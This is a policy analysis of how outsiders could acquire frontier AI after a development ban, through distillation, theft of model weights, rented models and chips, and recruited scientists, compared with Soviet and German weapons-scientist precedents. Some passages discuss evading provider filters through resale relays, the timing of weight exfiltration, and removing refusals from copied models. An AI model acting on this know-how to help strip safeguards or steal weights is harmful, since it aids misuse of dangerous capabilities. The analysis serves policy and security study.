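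Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that distillation clearly contributed to Kimi K3's capability but accounts for nowhere near all of it. In *On Kimi K3* he notes that an unofficial estimate of its index score falls exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, and that a model this large should be good even without distillation. He also judges that Moonshot, its developer, is closer to the frontier in post-training than in pre-training, which is what one would expect if Kimi K3 had learned from another model's answers.

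Chinese companies have other advantages that a small state would lack. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that they have far less compute than American companies but can devote a larger share of it to training, because fewer customers use their models. Some may also have chips they are not allowed to have. According to Quartz (2026), Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had acquired restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand.

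The risk of terrorism depends more on whether dangerous skills transfer along with ordinary ones than on the copied model's average score. The original model's safeguards do not transfer. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can help people gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the copied answers contain little on those subjects, because better reasoning helps with almost every subject. If this is right, a company cannot keep dangerous capabilities from being copied just by blocking the most dangerous questions.

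Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models scored 76. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Anthropic's filters had kept advanced hacking out of the answers that Moonshot could copy.

That explanation is plausible, but a six-month lag could also account for the result. The two institutes tested the American models with their filters off, and AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in hacking ability that April, which a model six months behind would have missed anyway. Kimi K3 also did better than GLM-5.2, the previous leading open model, which scored 24 per cent. Filters may slow the transfer of dangerous skills, but this comparison cannot show by how much.

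### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights gets the whole model, including capabilities the owner never offered to the public, and can then remove its refusals. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, sorts possible attackers into five classes and defines five matching security levels. A company at level 3, for example, can probably stop attackers up to class 3.

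| Class | Typical attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operation by a leading state cyber agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
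| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that defending against class 5 operations would take years of investment and help from national security agencies. Most terrorist groups would probably fall into class 1 or 2, and a rich one might reach class 3 by hiring criminals. Small states could plausibly run class 3 operations, and a few with strong intelligence services or a powerful ally could manage class 4.

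Companies have aimed for the middle of this scale. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, its policy said the company should be able to stop attackers such as terrorist organisations and criminal hackers, but not states that targeted it specifically. A year later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei was still asking for a law requiring developers to protect their weights, test their defences regularly and work with the government against major attackers.

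In two well-known leaks, the culprits had legitimate access. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In early 2024 an employee at a customer of the French developer Mistral leaked one of Mistral's models. These cases suggest that a recruited insider could be more useful to a thief than a team of hackers, although both predate the RAND study and neither involved breaking into a well-defended laboratory.

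RAND classifies attackers partly by how many skilled people they have, but AI has made that number a worse guide to what they can do. Anthropic's threat report describes individuals who kept up campaigns against several victims at once, work that would have needed many specialists a year earlier. Criminals whom the report links to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of one victim's cloud systems in about three hours, and took more than a terabyte of data from another company. None of these victims was an AI developer guarding its model weights, but an operation that needed ten professionals in 2024 may now need only a few.

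A frontier model is roughly a terabyte in size. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would take about three and a half hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the owner limited outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to one megabit per second, copying it would take 144 days, and security staff would have much longer to notice the theft. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's Mythos is probably at least as large, in which case stealing it would take at least as long.

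After copying the file, the thief would need chips to run it, and perhaps software that the developer had written for its own hardware. A small state could provide both more easily than a terrorist group. A group that stole a model might sell or publish it instead of running it.

### Renting models and chips

A customer who rents a model can use the most capable models on the market without owning any hardware, but only while the provider allows it. Anthropic initially offered its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. It also reports that some researchers working on dangerous pathogens turned to its weakest models because of its filters.

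Some people get around these barriers by buying access from the resellers who supply distillers, since those resellers serve anyone who pays. One relay served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them used Claude to draft a grant application for virus research at a state-associated laboratory. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Other users steal access. One criminal used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

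Governments can also cut off customers who have done nothing wrong. In June 2026, the US government briefly suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. It did so abruptly because of security concerns, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*. A small state that had built its hospitals, army or research around a rented model would have no good way to respond to such an order. This vulnerability gives the supplier leverage, but it also gives other governments a reason to prefer a somewhat weaker model that nobody can switch off.

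A customer that rents chips instead of a model can do its own training. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 10,000 H100s for the 117-day run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $56 million, compared with about $310 million to buy them. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost around $560,000.

The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites. American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, though a US rule of November 2026 has narrowed that gap.

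Large rentals are easy to notice. A cloud company knows when one customer uses 10,000 chips for four months, even if it cannot see what the customer is training, and it can end the contract partway through. A front company could hide the customer's identity more easily than the size of the job. But a terrorist group that rented a few dozen chips for a weekend to run a downloaded model would look like thousands of other customers.

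### What followers would lose if the leaders stopped

Chinese companies have talented researchers, a large domestic market and support from a powerful state, yet they still seem to gain a lot from American models and chips. Anthropic thinks the American lead, now at least several months, could grow to between 12 and 24 months if Washington stopped them from distilling American models and getting around chip controls. The Institute for Progress estimates that the lead would be 13 months without copying, which falls within that range. Both figures are guesses by parties to a policy debate, but if China depends this much on American technology, a small state would depend on it more.

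If the United States and China both stopped developing more advanced AI, outsiders would still have the models they had downloaded, the model answers they had stored and any weights they had stolen. They could use these to approach the level the two countries had reached. To go much beyond it, they would need their own research and training, because they would have no stronger model to copy.

A rough calculation shows what this does to their progress. Suppose capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute multiplied by the efficiency of methods. The leaders' compute has been growing about fivefold a year and their methods improving perhaps threefold. If outsiders' compute grows by a factor c a year and their methods by a factor g, their speed as a fraction of the leaders' former speed is

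r = log(c × g) ÷ log(5 × 3)

Outsiders who start six months behind the frozen leaders would pass them after 6 ÷ r months, where r is the outsiders' rate of progress divided by the leaders' rate before the freeze. If outsiders had to rely on their own research, their methods might improve by a factor of 1.2 to 2 a year.

| Outsiders' compute | Outsiders' methods, yearly gain | Speed r | Time to pass the frozen leaders | Position after five years, in months of progress at the old pace |
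|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1.2 | 0.07 | 7.4 years | 2 behind |
| No growth | 2 | 0.26 | 2 years | 9 ahead |
| Doubles each year | 2 | 0.51 | 1 year | 25 ahead |
| Grows fivefold each year | 3 | 1 | 6 months | 54 ahead |

The second row roughly matches Scher and colleagues' guess that the next closest actor would take the lead in a couple of years. In the final row, outsiders improve as fast as the leaders do now, which would require them to build an AI industry as large as America's.

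Without a ban, outsiders who stayed six months behind the leaders would be 54 months beyond today's frontier after five years. A ban could therefore put outsiders in the lead but leave them with much weaker AI than they would otherwise have had. In the second row, for example, they would lead but be 45 months short of what they could have reached by following the leaders.

Which of these comparisons matters depends on the danger. The absolute level matters for the risk that a terrorist group will use AI to cause mass deaths, or that somebody will build a superintelligence nobody can control. A ban lowers that level in every row but the last, where it makes no difference. If the concern is a hostile state becoming stronger than the countries that stopped, the relative position matters, and a long ban could make it worse. But the leaders would still have most of the world's chips and their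 old models, and could start training again if they saw an outsider getting close.

The calculation overstates most outsiders' prospects, because it starts them only six months behind. A country that has only downloaded Kimi K3 might need years to build up chips and staff before it could improve on the model. Outsiders could also do better than calculated if they stole a closed model, which would remove the six-month gap at once, or if strong AI agents raised r by doing research that outsiders lack the people for.

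Defenders now have a head start of four to seven months with the best closed models. Under a ban, they would lose it once outsiders caught up, but the threat would grow more slowly and they would have years to prepare for abilities they had already seen.

A ban would also make existing closed models better targets for theft. A stolen frontier model now loses most of its advantage within about six months, once an open model can do the same things. Under a ban, it might remain one of the best models for years, so a small state could justify a longer and more expensive operation to steal it. Developers would have to guard old models more heavily than they guard new ones today. They could delete the most dangerous models, but defenders could then no longer use them either.

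## How recruiting AI scientists could transfer capability

An outsider that wanted to go beyond the models it had copied would need people who can improve a model without a better one to imitate. Most people with that experience work for a few companies in the United States and China, and a ban would end much of their present work. The benefit of hiring them would depend on how much unpublished knowledge they have and how many chips the outsider could give them.

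### What a researcher takes to a new job

A researcher who leaves a top company knows training methods that have never appeared in print. Magic's secret recipe, with its roughly fiftyfold saving in compute, gives some idea of what such methods can be worth. Suppose a recruit knew enough to cut an outsider's compute requirement tenfold. If the outsider's own research improved its methods by a factor of g a year, the recruit would save it

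log 10 ÷ log g

years of work. At g = 3, roughly the rate for the whole field in the recent past, that is about two years. An outsider working alone under a ban might manage only g = 1.5, and then the same knowledge is worth nearly six years. So a recruit would probably be worth more under a ban than today.

Researchers also know which ideas failed, so an experienced recruit can quickly steer a new team away from them. Trade-secret law is hard to enforce here because a former employee can advise against a proposal without handing over any files.

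Practical skill matters most in large training runs, which public recipes cover badly. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who started a company in China, offered investors this kind of skill. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a 2023 document in which the company claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". That was probably optimistic, because Google's engineers rely on its own chips, internal software and a large support staff. A recruit managing a mixed batch of smuggled hardware would have to relearn part of the job.

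Finally, recruits may persuade others to follow them. If each one persuades k others on average, n initial recruits eventually become n ÷ (1 − k). With k = 0.5, 25 recruits become 50, and with k = 0.8 they become 125. These values are only illustrations, and k is presumably lower for a job that would be a crime at home. But a respected team leader could be worth far more to a recruiter than their own work would suggest, because colleagues might follow.

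A recruit's knowledge normally loses its value quickly, because the former employer develops better methods and others rediscover the ones the recruit knows. A ban would slow both processes, so a researcher who left on the last day before it took effect might still know some of the best methods in the world three years later.

### How many people there are to recruit

Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. They started from the lists of contributors that developers publish with their models:

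| Model | Developer's country | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | United States | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | United States | 559 |
| GPT-5 | United States | 470 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | China | 199 |
| Qwen3 | China | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | China | 168 |

These add up to 2,708, and Scher and colleagues raised the total to allow for companies such as Anthropic and xAI, which don't give enough detail to count. The resulting estimate of 5,000 is accurate only to the nearest few thousand. Some people on the lists did not build anything. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that the DeepSeek-V3 paper credits 148 people with research and engineering, 30 with labelling data and 17 with business and compliance. But the lists date from 2025 or earlier, and the companies have grown a great deal since, so 5,000 is now more likely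 too low than too high.

A much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. Scher and colleagues cite David Luan, who ran an AI laboratory at Amazon and said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with an enormous compute budget to develop a frontier model. This is one manager's opinion, and a government with fewer candidates to choose from would accept less qualified people.

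There are many more potential recruits outside these companies. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many of them could learn to do frontier work if someone gave them the chips and a year or two. Millions more have some basic technical knowledge of AI. Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025.

### What DeepSeek's small team had behind it

DeepSeek is the usual example of a small team that came close to the frontier. Its core team numbered only about 150 when it released its R1 reasoning model in early 2025, and its whole staff had passed 300 by the release of V4 in 2026, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek hires 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, application*. Only 31 of the 356 authors across DeepSeek's seven main papers worked on all seven, according to a June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution. The R1 paper named 18 of its 194 contributors as core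 contributors.

So a state might need a few dozen people of this quality and perhaps a hundred competent engineers working with them. DeepSeek's later growth does not change this estimate much. All of the roughly 150 jobs it advertised in September 2026 were for engineers, many of them to run the computing behind AI agents and online services for customers, which a secret project would not have.

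The team's background is less encouraging for a small state. Of the 271 authors whose careers the Hoover Institution could trace, 145 had only ever held positions at Chinese institutions, as had ten of the 31 regulars. The 80 authors with some American experience included the most cited people in the group, but many had only brief experience there. In the 2025 study, 31 of the 49 authors with American ties had spent only a year in the United States.

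Some of these matches look doubtful. The study matched names to a publication database and placed DeepSeek authors at a children's hospital in Boston and at a drug company, which suggests that it sometimes confused people who share a name. Such errors would inflate the American share, so DeepSeek may be even more homegrown than the figures suggest.

The evidence is mixed on how experienced DeepSeek's researchers were. Press reports often described them as novices, which Zegart and Johnston dispute. The median member of DeepSeek's regular team had 501 citations in early 2025, compared with 338 for OpenAI's o1 researchers. But the median for all DeepSeek authors was 249. Citations are also a poor measure of whether someone can rescue a failing training run.

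DeepSeek could recruit from hundreds of Chinese universities and research institutes. Small states have nothing comparable, so they would have to bring in experienced people from abroad or spend years training their own. DeepSeek's small team also had a lot of hardware. The company's $6 million figure covered only the final training run for V3, and Zegart and Johnston report expert estimates that its compute actually cost about half a billion dollars.

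### Fifty recruits, with and without chips

One per cent of 5,000 is 50 people, which is more than DeepSeek's regular team and about a third of the number who did research and engineering for V3. If 150 of the 5,000 were critical and a small state hired 50 at random, it would get one or two critical people on average and have a 22 per cent chance of getting none. A sensible recruiter would choose selectively, but the people it wanted most would also have the best offers from everyone else.

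The table shows how much compute 50 people would have, under the same assumptions about chips as before. Magic's four largest runs used a total of 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a rough guide to how much compute a good team uses to develop a new recipe.

| H100s | Price in mid-2025 | FLOP per person per year | Time to match Magic's four largest runs | Time for one run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
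| 16 | $500,000 | 10^22 | 16 years | 200 years |
| 100 | $3 million | 6 × 10^22 | 2.6 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 6 × 10^23 | 3 months | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | $310 million | 6 × 10^24 | 10 days | 117 days |

With 16 chips, the fifty scientists would have about a third of a chip each. They could adapt a downloaded model very well, write software, and develop ideas, but they could not find out which of those ideas work at large scale. The best of them would be bored within months, because access to many chips is a large part of what attracts such people to a job.

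With 1,000 chips, the team could develop its own methods and train models somewhat beyond DeepSeek-V3. With 10,000, it could train a model near today's frontier. If the ban had frozen the frontier at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, recruits who brought the leading developers' methods would need that much compute to match it, which would take 10,000 chips 19 months. A government with the same chips but no recruits would also have to work out the methods, and would probably ruin some expensive training runs while learning.

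By this reasoning, recruited scientists would help a state that already has thousands of chips develop advanced AI sooner, but would do little for anyone with only a roomful. This is an inference, and it would be wrong if a recruit knew a method that made small training runs far more powerful. Magic's results are the best reason to take that possibility seriously.

### Hiring, front companies, remote work and bribery

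Today an AI researcher can usually take a job abroad without breaking any law, provided that she leaves her employer's documents behind. But American export law treats sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, even within the United States, so it may require a licence. Because competition for AI engineers is fierce, companies now often bring trade-secret suits against former staff and the rivals who hire them, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise* reports that plaintiffs filed about 1,500 trade-secret cases of all kinds in American federal courts in 2025, 20 per cent more than the year before. An American court's judgment has little force, however, in a country that refuses to honour it.

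A government that expected engineers to refuse could hire them through a front company, and they might then help a forbidden project without knowing it. This would work best for narrow tasks, such as cleaning data or speeding up a piece of software. It would be hard to hide the purpose of a 10,000-chip training run from the person in charge of it. The danger is plausible, but none of the trade-secret cases below shows a government hiring AI researchers this way.

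A recruit who worked remotely would not need a visa or have to move her family. However, she would stay within reach of her own country's police and would have to log in regularly to a machine that intelligence services may be watching. The risk might be small for a few hours of advice a month, but a long training job would be much harder to conceal. Scher and colleagues foresaw a company in one country employing someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and their draft agreement makes each government responsible for stopping the part on its own territory.

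The last method is to pay or persuade an employee to take secrets while staying in the job. Ding's case is the best documented, because it went to trial. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The stolen secrets concerned Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. A few months after he began uploading, a young Chinese company offered to make him its chief technology officer. He later founded his own company and applied to a government-backed programme that recruits technical talent. While he was in China, an intern used his badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

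A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. The judge let the theft convictions stand, but said the evidence had shown the scheme to be "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Still, the uploads went on for almost a year. Ding received a sentence of one day less than 12 months, above the normal range of zero to six months, and is appealing. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

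A newer case involves OpenAI, though no court has yet tested the evidence at trial. On 30 September 2026 the company's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in a room where executives met each other and government officials. The next month the authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, and charged him with illegally intercepting conversations. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026) reports that the same model of recorder sells for $24 on Amazon. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that prosecutors later said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings on his computer, many containing "what may be trade secrets", and that he was often in touch with people affiliated with the Saudi government.

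Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the court prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence for that theory, and that a judge allowed his release on a $1 million bond in November. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* noted in October that the authorities had not publicly established that any government directed the recording or received anything from it. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights or source code.

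Another case shows how hard it is to stop a determined employee by monitoring the network. In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers from Iran on charges of stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies. The secrets mainly concerned the security of phone processors, not AI, and some allegedly went to Iran. According to San Jose Inside's *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google*, after Google's systems detected one of the engineers moving files, two of the three allegedly spent months photographing computer screens.

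None of these recent cases includes proof that a government paid an insider for AI secrets. But in a 2019 complaint, American prosecutors alleged that the Saudi government sent a Twitter employee and a member of his family at least $300,000. The Indian Express' *Former Twitter employees charged with Spying for Saudi Arabia* reports that he and a colleague allegedly looked into the accounts of the kingdom's critics. That sum would buy about ten H100s, so bribery can be cheap compared with almost anything else an AI project needs. However, the buyer still needs people who can use the documents a bribed employee supplies.

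### Where researchers go now, and what might move them

Top researchers change employers often but seem to change countries much less often. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) traced 100 researchers who had grown up or studied in China and who, in 2019, worked at American institutions and had a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to other countries.

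During these years, the United States gave Chinese researchers many reasons to leave. The government delayed visas and discussed banning all Chinese students, and prosecutors brought several prominent cases against researchers that later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 per cent said they felt the government was racially profiling them. If only 13 in 100 left under those conditions, salary alone may not attract many people to a country where they have no family and do not speak the language.

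At the same rate of 3 per cent over six years, 150 of the 5,000 would move to third countries. One small state would have to attract a third of them to get 50. The comparison is loose, because the sample included many academics and everyone in it had a large home country to return to. But it suggests that recruiting 1 per cent would be ambitious in normal times.

The few who leave can matter a great deal. One of the ten who went to China, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. The company became one of the leading open-weight developers in about three years. But Yang had the backing of a famous Chinese university, more than a billion dollars from investors and a city full of engineers to hire, and a small state could match at most the money.

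Some of the wealthiest small states are in the Gulf, where governments are also building very large data centres. They could offer recruits both pay and chips, and they can appeal to their own citizens abroad. Alfozan said on a podcast that he wanted to gain experience in America before returning home. He said he had heard this advice from Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman during a visit to the Bay Area in 2016. He also talked about forming a group of Saudi professionals there to advise companies in the kingdom. This is lawful, and governments everywhere try to win back talented emigrants, but it shows that a state can build a network inside the industry years before it needs one.

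Pay at the top companies is hard to compare with a foreign salary because much of it comes as shares. xAI has accused a former engineer of taking secrets about its Grok chatbot, selling millions of dollars of stock and joining a competitor. If a state hired 50 people at $5 million a year each, the team would cost $250 million a year, nearly as much as 10,000 H100s. At $1 million each, it would cost $50 million. A Gulf monarchy could afford either team, while a poor state might afford only the cheaper one and would then have no money left for chips.

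### What a ban would do to the supply

No government has ever banned frontier AI research, so any claim about how a ban would affect scientists is inference. A ban would put specialists out of work, but probably not all 5,000. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It allows work on medicine, robotics and other specific uses, and companies could keep selling the models they already had. If half of the 5,000 lost their jobs, a state that needed fifty specialists would have to recruit 2 per cent of those who had.

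A ban would also reduce researchers' legal pay. AI companies' share prices depend largely on the expectation of stronger models, and a ban would remove much of that expectation. An engineer who had held more than $1 million in company stock might, within months, be looking for a job teaching statistics. She might then consider a foreign offer of $1 million a year that she would have ignored before, because it could pay off her mortgage. Resentment could matter too, since some researchers would think the ban was a mistake and that they could continue their life's work only abroad.

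Several things would make researchers harder to recruit. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to want to be law-abiding and employed, so they think making dangerous research socially unacceptable would have a large effect. They point to biologists who agreed at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975 to avoid certain experiments with recombinant DNA. AI researchers may be open to something similar, judging by how many signed "Pacing the Frontier". However, Asilomar is a weaker precedent than it seems, because it left most of the field free to continue under guidelines, while a ban on superintelligence would require researchers to stop for perhaps decades.

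The law would also change. Under the draft, members may not fund, host, supervise, teach or otherwise assist banned research, so even a consultant who gave lectures abroad could break the rules. Each government would have to set penalties strong enough to deter violations. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity. Many people with parents, children or property at home would be deterred by the prospect of never being able to return safely, which is a much harsher consequence than Ding's sentence of less than a year.

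Visa policy could either spread AI expertise or help contain it. Many frontier researchers in America are foreigners, and their right to stay may depend on a job that a ban would abolish. Sending them home would give other countries a trained workforce, while letting them stay would have few drawbacks by comparison. Governments could also pay specialists to do permitted work, as they did with Soviet weapons scientists after 1991.

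China trains many AI specialists and could probably restrict their travel more easily than the United States could with its own. Most of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers have built their careers in China. A small state that could not persuade Americans to work for it might recruit Chinese engineers, who might be cheaper to hire and less well known, if the Chinese government let them leave or failed to notice.

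Recruits would be most plentiful in the first year or two after a ban, when thousands of people had fresh skills and lower incomes. After that, many would settle into other careers and their practical skill would fade, while legal universities would not be training replacements. But training AI models would become cheaper over time. A state that recruited early, and kept its scientists busy on small experiments while it collected hardware, would benefit from both the larger supply of recruits and the later fall in costs.

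### Why a small state could recruit openly and a terrorist group could not

A state outside the ban could advertise openly for AI scientists, because the work would be legal there. It could describe the project as a national AI institute, which might be true at first. It could offer enforceable contracts, residence for recruits' families, schooling, pensions and job titles that look respectable on a CV. A few well-known hires would reassure later recruits. Recruits would also have colleagues to work with and, in a rich state, chips.

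Recruiting openly risks alerting foreign governments, which can read the same advertisements. If thirty former frontier researchers turned up in one small capital, intelligence services would know where to look for a data centre. Sanctions could then cut off the state's supply of chips, leaving the scientists without the hardware they need. A state that had signed the ban would have to recruit in secret, and so would lose most of the advantages of recruiting openly.

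A terrorist group can offer almost none of this. Helping one is a serious crime in most countries, so it cannot advertise, and any stranger it approaches might be an informant. It cannot protect a recruit's family or guarantee next year's salary. Money alone would tempt few people who had just earned a fortune legally, so the group would be left with sympathisers, people under threat and people who don't know whom they are working for. The few thousand frontier specialists may include some sympathisers, but the group would have to find them before the police did.

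A terrorist group that managed to recruit frontier AI scientists would still have nowhere to use their rarest skill. A group with a dozen chips doesn't need someone who can keep 10,000 running. It would get more from a competent programmer who can run a downloaded model and remove its refusals, and AI agents increasingly help with that work. Millions of people already have enough technical knowledge to learn it. A ban on frontier research would barely change their number or their pay, so the unemployment it caused in San Francisco would make little difference to whom a terrorist group could realistically recruit.

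## What weapons programmes show about recruiting scientists

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 is the nearest precedent for a sudden surplus of people with dangerous skills. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 per cent in three years, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, and people who had spent their careers on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons faced layoffs and late pay. Western governments feared that Iran, Libya or North Korea would hire them.

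### The exodus that did not happen

In 1992 the United States and its partners set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, and a sister centre in Ukraine followed a year later. Both gave weapons scientists grants for civilian research in their own countries. The Congressional Research Service (2005) describes the larger American effort they belonged to, which also paid to dismantle missiles and guard weapons stores. By the early 2000s, half the scientists in a survey of twenty Russian institutes had received a grant from the centres or another Western source. Russia later withdrew from the ISTC, which moved to Kazakhstan in 2015, and the United States left the Ukrainian centre in 2026.

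Carrigan (2007) writes in *Learning to build the bomb* that the feared exodus of former Soviet scientists to hostile states never happened, and that the many who emigrated went to the West. Schweitzer (2000) similarly reports in *Swords into Market Shares* that tens of thousands of people left their laboratories, many to work as traders or handymen, but few weapons specialists sold secrets.

The grants probably deserve only part of the credit, since official reports and academic studies found that the job programmes were progressing slowly. A shortage of buyers may have mattered as much. Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a Soviet biological weapons institute, wrote in his memoir that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. The next year he approached the president of Kalmykia, a republic within Russia. He got no response, according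 to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

The record also has gaps. About 300 scientists from the main Soviet biological weapons organisation moved to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and nobody knew how many others had gone to countries of concern. Vyacheslav Danilenko worked for three decades at a leading Soviet nuclear weapons institute. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for a CIA journal, that Iran appears to have brought him in to teach its engineers a specialised skill. Danilenko denies helping Iran's nuclear programme and says his work at the institute had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, according to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011).

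Foreign students were going to Russia to learn while Western governments watched for scientists leaving it. Parrish and Robinson (2000) describe this as a shift from emigration to "brain drain through training". In July 1998 the Russian government closed a programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg on national security grounds. But Carrigan reports that by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

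Carrigan thinks that states that built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost never hired foreigners for any significant part of the work and relied on their own citizens instead. In the early years they often sent these citizens abroad to learn, usually under the label of civilian energy. Five heads of South African laboratories, for example, had trained at Argonne, an American national laboratory. The Manhattan Project is a large exception, because refugees from Europe did much of its physics. But they had come to America to live, and most of them badly wanted Germany to lose the war.

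If AI follows this pattern, a small state would gain more from its own citizens who return home after working at a leading AI company than from foreigners it tries to hire after a ban. It would have to place those citizens years in advance, and they could no longer train there if a ban ended the company's work.

### What Russian scientists were willing to consider

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists, and about a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Among those who had received a Western grant, 12 per cent would consider it, compared with 25 per cent of the rest. The two groups were the same size, so these figures imply 18.5 per cent overall, slightly below the 21 per cent that Ball gave in a lecture at the Wilson Center.

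Ball concluded that "the programs work". But the scientists who win Western grants may be the more successful ones, who have less reason to leave anyway. Ball and Gerber partly answer this objection in their conference paper, also called *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, which reports that Russian grants did not reduce willingness. If success alone explained the difference, scientists with Russian grants should have been less willing too. The survey still cannot rule out that Western grants went to people who already had friends and sympathies in the West. The ISTC programme also paid for the survey, which was meant to evaluate the programme.

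A more serious problem with the sample was that Russia's nuclear ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed most of the people who knew how to build a bomb. Among the scientists it did reach, those with experience of weapons research were as willing to go as those without. Older scientists, women and people living around Moscow were less willing. *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, a later analysis of the same 602 people, found that younger scientists felt less bound by a duty to society. That is a little worrying, because AI researchers tend to be young.

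However, saying yes to a survey question is easier than acting on the answer. A fifth of the tens of thousands who left Russian laboratories would be thousands of people, but there are only a handful of publicly known cases of scientists helping a hostile state. A scientist who moved to Pyongyang had to leave their family or uproot it, learn a language and trust a dictator to pay.

As an illustration only, if the same rates held for the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, 1,250 of them (25 per cent) would be willing to consider working for a hostile state without any support, and 600 (12 per cent) would be with grants. A similar employment scheme for AI researchers could therefore halve the number of willing people and still leave far more than the fifty or so that a small state might need. Preventing recruitment would then depend mostly on the obstacles between considering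 a move and making one.

### German engineers abroad

The largest transfers of weapons scientists in the twentieth century followed Germany's defeat in 1945. The United States took Wernher von Braun and the leading rocket engineers, kept them together, gave them money and eventually made them citizens. Von Braun's team later designed the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon.

The Soviet Union recruited German specialists by force. Early on 22 October 1946, soldiers woke them at home and told them to pack for Russia, as Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* recounts. The Soviet authorities moved about 2,500 specialists, some 300 of whom knew rocketry. Many of the rocket engineers ended up on an isolated lake island. Sergei Korolev, who became the chief Soviet rocket designer, disliked their involvement from the beginning and saw them as potential competitors. Progress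 took far longer than Moscow had hoped, according to War on the Rocks. The Germans saved the Soviet programme some time at first, but Korolev's own engineers launched the first satellite in 1957, after most of the Germans had gone home.

Egypt is a better guide to what a small state could do, because it began hiring Germans without the large industries and many engineers that both of those countries already had. In 1960 three rocket specialists from a research institute in Stuttgart, Eugen Sänger, Wolfgang Pilz and Paul Goercke, brought designs to Cairo and took senior posts in a new missile programme. Front companies in Europe bought the parts and recruited more staff. A factory was running by the end of 1961, and in July 1962 Egypt made four test flights, all reportedly successful. It planned to have 900 missiles by 1970.

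NTI's *Egypt Missile Overview* reports that none of the rockets the engineers built for Egypt entered service, because the programme could not solve its guidance problems. The rockets flew, but the team lacked the skills to turn them into a usable weapon.

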